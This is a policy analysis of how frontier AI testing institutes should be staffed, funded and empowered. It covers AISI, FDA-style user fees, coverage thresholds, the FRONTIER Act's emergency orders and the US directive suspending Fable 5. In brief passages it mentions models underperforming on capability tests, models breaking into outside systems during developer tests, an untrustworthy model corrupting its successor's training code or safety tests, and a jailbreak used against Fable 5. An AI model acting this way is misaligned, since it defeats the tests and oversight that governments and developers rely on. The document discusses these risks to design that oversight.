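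AISI also offers things that a job at a company may not. In its advertisement for technical roles, it promises early access to several companies' unreleased models, direct influence on government, and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". It can consider applicants of any nationality for some roles. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that AISI has been effective at recruiting top technical people into government despite the lower salaries.

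A country that copied only the salary bands would therefore miss much of what worked in recruitment. Access to models matters in particular because it depends on the companies' cooperation while testing is voluntary. A legal right of access would help an institute recruit staff as well as test models.

### What could reverse the success?

Exceptions to hiring by open competition are temporary. Stuart (2024), then head of the Civil Service Commission, told departments that the first approval lasts up to two years. If AISI had 100 people on two-year terms with evenly spread start dates, 50 terms would end each year. Many people would presumably stay, but AISI would have to arrange an extension or a permanent post for each, and a competitor could make them an offer in the meantime.

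At the AI Security Institute (AISI), turnover is easiest to see among senior leaders. Ollie Ilott, an early director, became an acting director general in the parent department in August 2025, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Adam Beaumont was director by December 2025, as AISI recorded in its review of that year. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, its chief technology adviser, became vice-chair in September 2026 and also took a post advising the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

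Some of this turnover is healthy, since Ilott took his knowledge of AISI to a more senior post in the department. But developers give access partly because they trust particular people, and a new director has to earn that trust. The June advertisement asked the director to stay for at least three years and the chief research officer for one, but neither commitment was binding. Leaders' moves are weak evidence of whether engineers are leaving. An institute should publish its turnover among technical staff every year, so that Parliament can see a problem before it weakens the testing.

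The abolition of AISI's parent department in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. The department's annual report, dated 14 July, called AISI the leading government capability in its field. By 22 July Burnham's new government was disbanding the department, and peers were asking what would happen to the money for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). In September ministers admitted that parts of the former department still had nowhere to go (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*).

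AISI fared better in the change than those parts did, moving to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. But the £240 million was part of its old department's settlement, and the Commission had granted the larger allowance of hiring exceptions to that department too, so neither belonged to AISI. A statute could give the institute its own budget line and power to set pay and recruit that would survive the next reorganisation. Parliament could still change these, but it would have to do so openly.

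FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes another way round US civil service rules. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation outside the civil service that works mainly for the government. Such a centre can hire and pay more flexibly than an agency, but the government would still need officials who understood its work well enough to supervise it.

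### Why testers need to do research

An institute has to keep developing new tests because existing ones soon stop being useful. This means designing harder tasks, paying human experts to attempt them, checking that models cannot cheat, and finding out what the results imply about real attacks. IFP's budget reflects this by allotting nearly twice as much to developing evaluations and standards as to monitoring AI and running the tests.

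The institute could borrow developers' tests, but these would miss any risk the developers had not thought to test for, which might include supply-chain attacks. A developer could also train its models on the tests it had lent. An institute with its own methods can check whether a developer's methods are any good, and it has something to offer in return. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

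Research also helps an institute keep its staff. A good researcher who spent every week running last year's tests would fall behind the field and probably leave for a company. In the example of 26 models a year, the institute needs 50 testers at busy times but only 20 on average. It could use the spare time, equal to 30 full-time people, for research. But tests have legal deadlines and research usually doesn't, so managers will be tempted to take people off research whenever a model arrives. The law or the budget should reserve some posts for research alone.

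How widely an institute's research should range is debatable. AISI's Alignment Project has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams working on making AI systems behave as intended. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff and think AISI should not become a research funder. Their warning is sensible for projects far from testing, because the same few experts have to choose and supervise the grants. But an institute of 200 people cannot solve every measurement problem itself, and grants for better tests of sabotage or loss of control might save it more time than they take to manage.

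The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view of staffing in November 2026, writing that Britain will need to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier of AI development. The costs of doing so are continuing, and meeting them depends on where the money comes from.

### Appropriations, settlements and gifts

Most agencies depend on money that the legislature grants each year. This keeps them accountable, but their funding may not keep up with their work. President Biden requested $50 million for the US institute, now called CAISI, for fiscal year 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). FedScoop reports that the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, even though models had become far more capable.

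Support in Congress has grown. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A House committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would put CAISI into law with $20 million a year. According to FedScoop, its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said the real need would be closer to $100 million. A discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, so an authorisation alone does not allow an institute to offer an engineer a three-year post.

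IFP also lists ways for the administration to find money without waiting for Congress. NIST can redirect much of its laboratory account of about $1.1 billion, and other agencies could lend staff or buy tests from CAISI. These measures would help in an emergency, but an institute that relied on them would compete with the rest of NIST for money every year.

Britain's four-year settlement is better for planning, because AISI can commission a long study or promise somebody a career. But ministers can still reopen it, and a flat £60 million a year may buy less testing each year if the models keep improving. AISI's costs need not rise as fast as the models' abilities, because computing gets cheaper and AI can read transcripts. Even so, a four-year budget should include a review after two years.

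IFP also supports a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit that could take money from industry and philanthropists for fellowships and joint projects. Congress would have to create it by passing the EPIC Act. The idea has merit for fellowships, but it would be a poor way to pay for tests because a company can stop giving after a bad result. A compulsory fee avoids that particular danger, and the United States has more than 30 years of experience with one.

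### Drug user fees since 1992

In the 1980s drug companies and patients complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to review new medicines. The FDA answered that it had too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees to hire more. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. By 1997 it aimed to approve or refuse 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiated new goals.

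Congress's auditors found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The extra staff seem to explain much of this drop. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2003 that approval times depended on how many reviewers the FDA had, and that the source of their salaries made little difference. An ordinary appropriation of the same size might have worked as well, but Congress had not provided one.

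The evidence on safety is mixed. The auditors found that the FDA had withdrawn about 3.5% of the new drugs it approved between 1993 and 2000 on safety grounds (nine drugs), against 3.1% of those from the eight years before (six drugs). The difference could easily be chance. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of no more than 56,000.

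The same year, Carpenter and other colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs it approved at other times. The 95% confidence interval was wide (1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the likely cause is that reviewers hurried to meet the deadline. A government could adopt the fees without the same deadlines.

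The effect of fees on the FDA's independence is harder to measure, because we can't observe how the agency would have acted without them. Critics have good reason to worry about the funding structure. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, so the agency would have to dismiss many reviewers if Congress let the law authorising them lapse. The regulated companies help negotiate the FDA's performance goals each time the law is renewed. For the first ten years, the fees sped up approvals, but the FDA could not spend them on monitoring approved drugs for side effects. The auditors also found that the FDA had cut staff in other programmes to maintain the spending on reviews that the law required.

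### What fees on AI developers might look like

An institute that costs $130 million and tests 26 models a year would have to charge $5 million per model to cover its costs. For comparison, the FDA charges about $4.7 million for a full drug application in fiscal 2026. A $5 million fee would be 1% of annual revenue for a company at California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

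Charging a fee for each test, however, would give the institute a reason to demand more tests, and its income would fall in years with few tests while its staff still needed paying. Most of the money from American drug fees now comes from annual charges, and about a fifth comes from applications. An annual levy on frontier developers, perhaps in proportion to their revenue from the models the law covers, would suit an AI institute better. A developer would owe the same amount whatever its model's test results.

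Relying on fees is harder for AI than for medicines, because hundreds of companies pay drug fees but only a few build frontier models. If four companies shared the cost equally and one left the country, the institute would lose a quarter of its fee income. A company could therefore threaten to leave during a dispute over a test. A foreign developer that published open weights might pay nothing and still create a good deal of work for the institute.

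For that reason, public money over several years should cover the permanent staff, the research and the secure facilities. The levy could pay for the extra testers, lawyers and computing that compulsory testing requires, or about $45 million of the $130 million in my example above. Parliament or Congress should set the rate and the performance goals without negotiating them with the companies. The law should also let the institute spend the levy on incidents and on monitoring after release, to avoid the limits placed on the FDA's fees in their first ten years. The FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first application, and an AI law could do the same.

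## Which models must be submitted, and when?

An institute's workload depends on which models the law covers and when developers must submit them. Ideally, the rule for coverage would let developers tell before training whether the law will apply to a model, and would still identify the dangerous models a few years later, but no single measure does both well.

| Trigger | Dangerous model it can miss | Harmless model it can catch |
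|---|---|---|
| Training computation | An efficiently trained model just below the line | A large model that its developer trained wastefully |
| Measured ability | A model that underperforms in the test, or has a dangerous ability the test leaves out | A model that answers exam questions well but is little help in an attack |
| Company size | A start-up's model | A rich retailer's shopping assistant |
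| Number of users | A model that only its developer and a few customers use | A popular homework helper |
| Substantial modification | A model that becomes dangerous through many small updates | A model with a new but trivial feature |

### Computation and ability

Lawmakers usually start with training computation, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a typical language model, this is about 6 × parameters × tokens of training data, because processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and learning from it takes another four. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the institutes' first joint exercise, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's of 10^26.

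A developer can do this calculation before training begins, and officials can check it roughly against the number of chips used. But the same amount of computation produces more capable models as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations with about 2.2 × 10^25, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover the new model. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with far less computation. The measure also excludes the computation a model uses after training, which affects what it can do too.

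A trigger based on measured ability avoids these problems, but someone has to test each model first to find out whether the law requires an official test. The developer would presumably run this first test, and would have an incentive to run it badly. A fixed benchmark score would also become outdated. If only the best model reaches it in 2026, every cheap model may reach it in 2028, and the institute would receive far more submissions than it needs. A classified threshold, like the White House's, is harder to game, but companies have to ask officials whether it applies to their models.

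The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria that include its capabilities and number of users. This gives most companies a clear rule and lets officials correct its mistakes. But officials can only designate a dangerous model below the threshold if they know about it, which is one reason for an institute to keep testing models that developers don't have to submit.

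Rules on modification need to compare each version of a model with the last one officials tested. Suppose the law instead requires a new test only when a single update raises a model's score by at least 10%. Ten updates of 9% each would raise the score by 137% without requiring a test. If the 10% were measured from the last tested version, the second update would require one.

### The FRONTIER Act

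The main American bill on frontier AI, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses a combination of computation, company size and modification to determine which developers must publish reports and undergo private checks. It does not require an official test before release, but Congress could use the same criteria in a testing law.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It replaces a much longer discussion draft they released in June. One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee stage and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*,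 2026).

There has been little progress since then. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators that month blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in November and that the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act within weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. It is unclear which committee would then handle it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has declined to rule out a special panel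 on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one.

The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before. Revenue and spending include those of affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, at or before deployment; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
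| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register; send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

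The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a start-up that trains a frontier model must at least report on it, but it can avoid the audit. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A company could do several such runs before its spending reached $1 billion.

King, who supports the bill, criticises the top tier for requiring both high revenue and high spending. A research company that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. King would put a developer in the top tier if it passed either threshold. Large retailers and banks would still be excluded unless they had trained a model above the computation threshold.

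King also objects that officials could raise the computation threshold but never lower it. They would have to consider an increase at least every two years. If training becomes more efficient, even the most capable model could eventually fall below the threshold. King suggests letting officials adjust it in either direction and, preferably, also covering any model that scores highly enough on benchmarks chosen by the Department of Commerce. To avoid coverage, a developer would then have to keep both the model's computation and its scores low, and low scores would make the model less attractive to customers.

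States might not be able to fill these gaps. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws this clause targets. A badly set coverage threshold would therefore matter more in this bill than in a state law that other states could improve on.

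Khan compares audits and official tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. But while it is reasonable to base a developer's paperwork on its size, size is a poor basis for deciding whether officials should examine its model.

The bill's definition of a substantial modification is also rather circular. It covers a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Officials would have 180 days to write criteria, which would determine how often developers had to report.

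### When should the test happen?

| When testing is due | What officials can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, expected size and security | There is no model to test |
| During training | Saved copies of the unfinished model | Later training may add abilities |
| Before internal deployment | A capable model that staff do not yet rely on | The product and its safeguards may not exist |
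| Before limited release | The model and the vetting of its first users | Safeguards for the public may be unfinished |
| Before public release | The finished product | The developer may have used the model for months |
| After modification | The changed product and records of its use | Harm from the earlier version may already have happened |

An institute can't run a full test at each of these points. It could run short, mostly automated checks during training, for example each time computation doubles beyond a set level. An alarming result would give the developer a reason to stop and investigate. Developers can pause training when they want to, and Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, though it did so voluntarily and chose when.

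The law must also define release carefully. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which Khan reproduces and analyses, would require an official test before "public release". That rule might never have applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. The FRONTIER Act covers any deployment to a third party, so it would include such a release. If the deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer can postpone its public report but must still send the report to the government.

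The bill makes an exception when a developer shares a model mainly so that a third party can help develop or evaluate it. Outside testing would be difficult without this exception, but a company could abuse it by calling its early customers evaluators. Limiting how many evaluators get access, or what they may use the model for, would make that harder.

### Models that developers already use

A developer can use a model internally long before selling it, and companies have held models stronger than anything they offered the public. Steidler (2026), in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, recounts that Anthropic brought Mythos to the Trump administration's attention on 7 April and said it was too dangerous for public release. In AISI's simulated attack that month, Mythos got well ahead of the next best model. METR's risk report of early 2026 covered internal models at four companies.

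A model can cause harm before any customer uses it, as happened when models broke into outside systems during tests at Anthropic and OpenAI. A thief could also steal a model's weights while it is still secret.

Internal use can affect later models too, because developers now use AI to help build them. If an untrustworthy model helps write the training code or safety tests for its successor, testing the first model six months later will not remove the faults that model introduced. By then the developer's engineers may also depend on the model for their daily work, and the developer will have a strong reason to dispute a bad result.

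OpenAI's blueprint partly recognises the problem. It says that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough about how abilities are developing, and proposes that certified private assessors periodically examine highly capable models in internal use. The FRONTIER Act would have large developers send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless officials agreed to another schedule. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow by about half between summaries.

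Testing a model before internal deployment would give an earlier warning, but developers have to run a model to find out what it can do, so the law cannot forbid all use before the test. The requirement could apply from the first time staff use the model for real work or let it act on company systems without approving each step. Companies would fairly object that waiting several weeks would slow all their research, including safety research. As a compromise, the law could require companies to notify the institute and give it access on the first day of such use, and let them use the model under supervision while the institute tests it. The model could not change training code or security settings on its own until the test was over.

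### Open weights

Officials should run a separate check before a developer publishes a model's weights, even if they have already tested the hosted version. A hosted service may pass because its filters work well, but people who download the weights can run the model without those filters. The institute should therefore test the model without safeguards, with good tools, and after some further training that an attacker could afford. It should also compare the model with those already free to download.

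This check must be finished before an open-weight model is published, because the developer cannot fix or withdraw downloaded copies. Khan points out that incident reporting also works badly for these models, because the developer cannot see how people use them.

The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer would need to publish a new report even if it had been selling access to the same model for months. But the developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time, which would leave officials no time to read the report before the weights spread.

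Moonshot followed what may be a better sequence with Kimi K3, offering the model as a service 11 days before its deadline for publishing the weights. A law could require developers to wait longer, perhaps six weeks, between launching the service and publishing the weights. The delay would be a real drawback for researchers and small businesses that rely on open models, but they could use the hosted version in the meantime.

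### When the deadline passes

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would assess the abilities and safeguards of the most capable models and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release its model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set a deadline for each test to prevent indefinite delay. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, "developers should be permitted to deploy without penalty".

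Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, objects that such a duty binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. The duty would therefore be weakest when CAISI had the most work. OpenAI also wants the duty to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, so it would never take effect if Congress never funded them.

Suppose that developers release 24 covered models a year and each test occupies one team for six weeks. Testing them all would take 144 team-weeks. If each team works 44 weeks a year, allowing for holidays and training, two teams supply 88 team-weeks. That is enough for between 14 and 15 tests, so about nine releases go untested. If each test took four weeks, as in the earlier cost estimate, the same two teams would miss only two releases.

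Four teams would supply 176 team-weeks, more than the 144 needed. At IFP's rates, two extra teams of ten would cost about $7 million a year before overheads. But if 24 releases fell at random through the year, any given six-week period would have about a 15% chance of containing five or more, and all four teams would be busy when the fifth arrived. Real launches probably cluster more than this, as three did on 22 September 2026, because companies respond to their rivals.

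The next table shows what would happen if six models arrived at once and the law allowed eight weeks for each test. For triage, it assumes that the institute screens every model for one week and that half then need five more weeks.

| Rule | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic clearance after eight weeks | Four models go out without a finished test | Two models go out without a finished test |
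| Automatic delay until the test is finished | All tested, the last after 18 weeks | All tested, the last after 12 weeks |
| One extension of four weeks, then clearance | Two models go out without a finished test | All tested, the last after 12 weeks |
| Triage, with clearance after eight weeks | All screened, but one that needs a full test does not get it | All screened, and full tests finished within seven weeks |

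Automatic clearance protects developers from a slow or hostile government, but it rewards them for submitting models at busy times and handing over records late. Starting the review period only when the institute has working access to the model and complete documents would reduce that advantage. Automatic clearance would also leave lawmakers with little pressure to fund the institute properly, since an understaffed institute would not delay any launch.

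Under automatic delay, understaffing at the institute would hurt the companies, which would probably lobby for a bigger institute budget. But a government could keep a model off the market by understaffing the institute, without showing that the model was dangerous. People who need the new model to defend their own systems would also have to wait.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic permission. This works when a few launches briefly cluster together, but not when the institute permanently has too few testers, as the column for two teams shows. The institute should have to explain each extension in writing, so that Congress can see whether the cause was an unusual model or a lack of testers.

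Triage makes better use of a small staff. Over a year, screening 24 models and fully testing 12 of them would take 24 + 12 × 5 = 84 team-weeks, just within the capacity of two teams. But a quick screening can miss problems. For example, if CAISI had used only openly malicious requests, it would not have found that GLM-5.2 accepts similar work without the malicious framing. The institute should fully test a few randomly chosen models that passed the screening to learn how often the screening is wrong.

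Triage with one extension would suit hosted models. If the institute had not finished testing after the extension, the developer could release the model while testing continued, because it could still change or withdraw the service later. Open weights should not get automatic clearance, because nobody can reverse their release, but the institute should not be able to delay them forever by doing nothing. After a fixed period, it should have to finish testing or present its reasons to whoever has the legal power to stop the release.

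## Who may stop a release, and on what grounds?

In June 2026 the Trump administration wanted to restrict an AI model it thought unsafe, but no US statute set out how an official could do that. The administration instead used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Two of Anthropic's newest models became unavailable that evening to Americans as well as foreigners.

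### The Fable 5 directive

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the country because, under US export rules, giving them access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to their home country. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

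Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the government acted after discovering a way to jailbreak Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic understood that the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company watched a demonstration in which the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. Anthropic found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

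Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had secret evidence. But officials gave the company only verbal evidence, and their letter did not specify the national security concern, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the order was a mistake.

The directive restricting Anthropic's models ended in stages. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a limited set of users. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive began, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted it in a letter. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) notes that the Commerce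 Department had still not explained the controls.

The order's legal basis was almost as unclear as the reasons for it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the basis as national security export controls, while Anthropic's statement mentions only "national security authorities". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on civilian export controls, exempts most decisions made under it from the general law that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. If Commerce relied on that act, Anthropic could have argued that the order was unconstitutional but could not have brought the usual claim that an agency had acted without good reason.

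Export controls were also a poor fit for the apparent danger. The order did not restrict American users, though an American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. Chatham House points out that the order did cover cyber defenders in allied countries. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would have cut off those defenders while leaving the model available to American criminals.

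The FRONTIER Act would create a power designed for this kind of case. The table compares its emergency orders with the June directive.

| Protection | Fable 5 directive | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | No specific details in the letter | A preliminary basis at first, then full findings |
| Chance to fix the problem first | Anthropic had to act the same evening | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent |
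| Narrow scope | All foreign nationals, for both models | May cover only certain users, uses or channels |
| Expiry date | None made public | 45 days for a first order, 90 for a final one |
| Conditions for lifting the order | None made public | In the order itself |
| Appeal | Very limited under export law | A hearing, then a federal court |

### How an emergency order would work

Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and use inside the company as well as release, so the secretary could stop staff from using an unreleased model.

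The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The decision therefore comes by day 40 at the latest, and the order lapses on day 45. At the hearing, the secretary has to show the developer all the information behind the order and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase. In US procurement rules, which use the same test for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof.

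To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two together could last 135 days. The secretary can renew the final order any number of times, but must make a new finding on current facts each time. A developer can apply for release from an order at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

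Courts offer limited protection because, except on constitutional questions, they cannot review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. If Commerce had used this procedure against Fable 5, the order could have stayed in force for the same 18 days without a judge reviewing it. The hearing might not have provided an independent check either, because the secretary can choose the hearing officer. A company could lose six weeks of sales before anyone independent of the secretary examined the evidence.

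Once the case reaches court, the developer has the harder task. The judge can set a final order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or unlawful. Under this test, the judge checks whether the secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, and must uphold a reasonable order even if the judge would have decided differently. The order also stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A better balance would keep the secretary's power to act within hours but let a judge review a provisional order after, say, 14 days.

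A company that breaks an order faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are a crime, according to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill's text, from the US House of Representatives, sets the maximum prison term at ten years. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. A $10 million fine is about 7% of that, which some executives might decide to pay, but few would risk prison.

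An order would also cover new versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly changing and renaming a banned model. Unless it exempted them, the order would also cover later models trained largely on the first one's output. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unrelated person who had already downloaded open weights could generally keep using them.

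### Would the bill have prevented the June order?

The bill makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop an order that bypassed the procedure. This clause looks like a direct response to what happened in June.

However, the clause applies only when officials act wholly or largely because of an imminent catastrophic risk, a term the bill reserves for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An official who cited a lesser danger, or an ordinary worry about foreign access to American technology, could argue that the clause did not apply. The June letter gave no specific reason. A developer who received a letter like that would have to prove why officials acted, which is difficult when they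 won't explain. Congress could close much of this gap by applying the same procedure to any federal order that restricts a released frontier model on safety or security grounds.

On the public evidence, the secretary would have had trouble justifying an emergency order against Fable 5, because a few known, minor software flaws fall far short of a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic's argument that rival models could find the same flaws would have been less decisive than it sounds. The bill excludes harm from publicly available information only if the public can get that information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This limit is sensible, because without it every developer could avoid responsibility by pointing to the others' models.

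The details may change. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan announced a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

### Other answers to the same question

Two days before the directive, Anthropic itself had asked for the government to have the power to stop releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company published a detailed framework the same day. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks in any of four areas: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*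 reports that fines for violations would depend on global revenue.

Amodei based his proposal on aviation safety. In a summary of the proposals, Fudan University describes the ground for blocking a model as "unacceptable risks". Aviation regulators have made that idea precise. For large passenger aircraft, they generally expect a catastrophic failure to have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour, and a manufacturer has to show that its design complies before it can sell the aircraft. Engineers can support such a number with decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often a new AI model will help somebody attack a power grid. A government that copied the aviation rule, including the manufacturer's burden of proof, might never approve a frontier model. A power to block is less demanding, since a release stays lawful until the government objects.

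In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was narrower than the June proposals suggested. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved first, since it had lost two models to an unexplained letter. The draft would have prevented another order like the June one if it had also ruled out export controls.

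Requiring a court's permission need not be slow, because American judges can issue a temporary order within a day or two in urgent cases. The main difficulty is the evidence. A government lawyer would have to prove imminent danger to a judge with no technical staff, using tests that may be days old and partly secret, while the model stayed on sale. This delay might be tolerable for a hosted service, but if the developer was about to publish the weights, they could be public before the judge had read the papers, which could make the case pointless. A law could allow officials to hold back an open-weight release for a few days while they applied to the court.

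The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give testers the central role. Developers would have to submit their models before offering them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says that the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and that developers who did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

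The bill mainly imposes a duty to test. It bans a release if the developer has not taken part in testing or has withheld information, but it sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had performed very badly in testing. To stop a release, the government would have to show only that the developer had not complied, which is far easier than proving that the model is dangerous. But if compliance means waiting until the department has finished, slow testing could work as an unofficial veto, and the developer would have no finding to appeal. The Senate sent the bill to a committee in September 2025, and it was still there when the main debate moved to later proposals.

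Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead let Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would also require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their models, without which they might be unable to obey an order to stop. Congress should not pass both emergency powers as they stand, because a developer could then receive conflicting orders from two departments.

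| Design | Who decides | What justifies stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 directive | Commerce Department | A national security concern that it did not explain |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce, with later court review | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's June framework | Government, with independent tests | Catastrophic risk in one of four areas |
| Anthropic's October draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |
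| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department runs the tests | The developer's failure to take part |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consultation | A threat of catastrophic harm |

All these designs except Anthropic's October draft leave the first decision to the executive branch. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that government must keep its own authority to act even if private firms eventually do most of the checking. That seems right, since a private tester cannot order anyone to stop. But the official who gives the order need not also run the tests. Testers who only report what they found have less reason to skew their results to suit what the minister wants to do.

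### One test result under three standards

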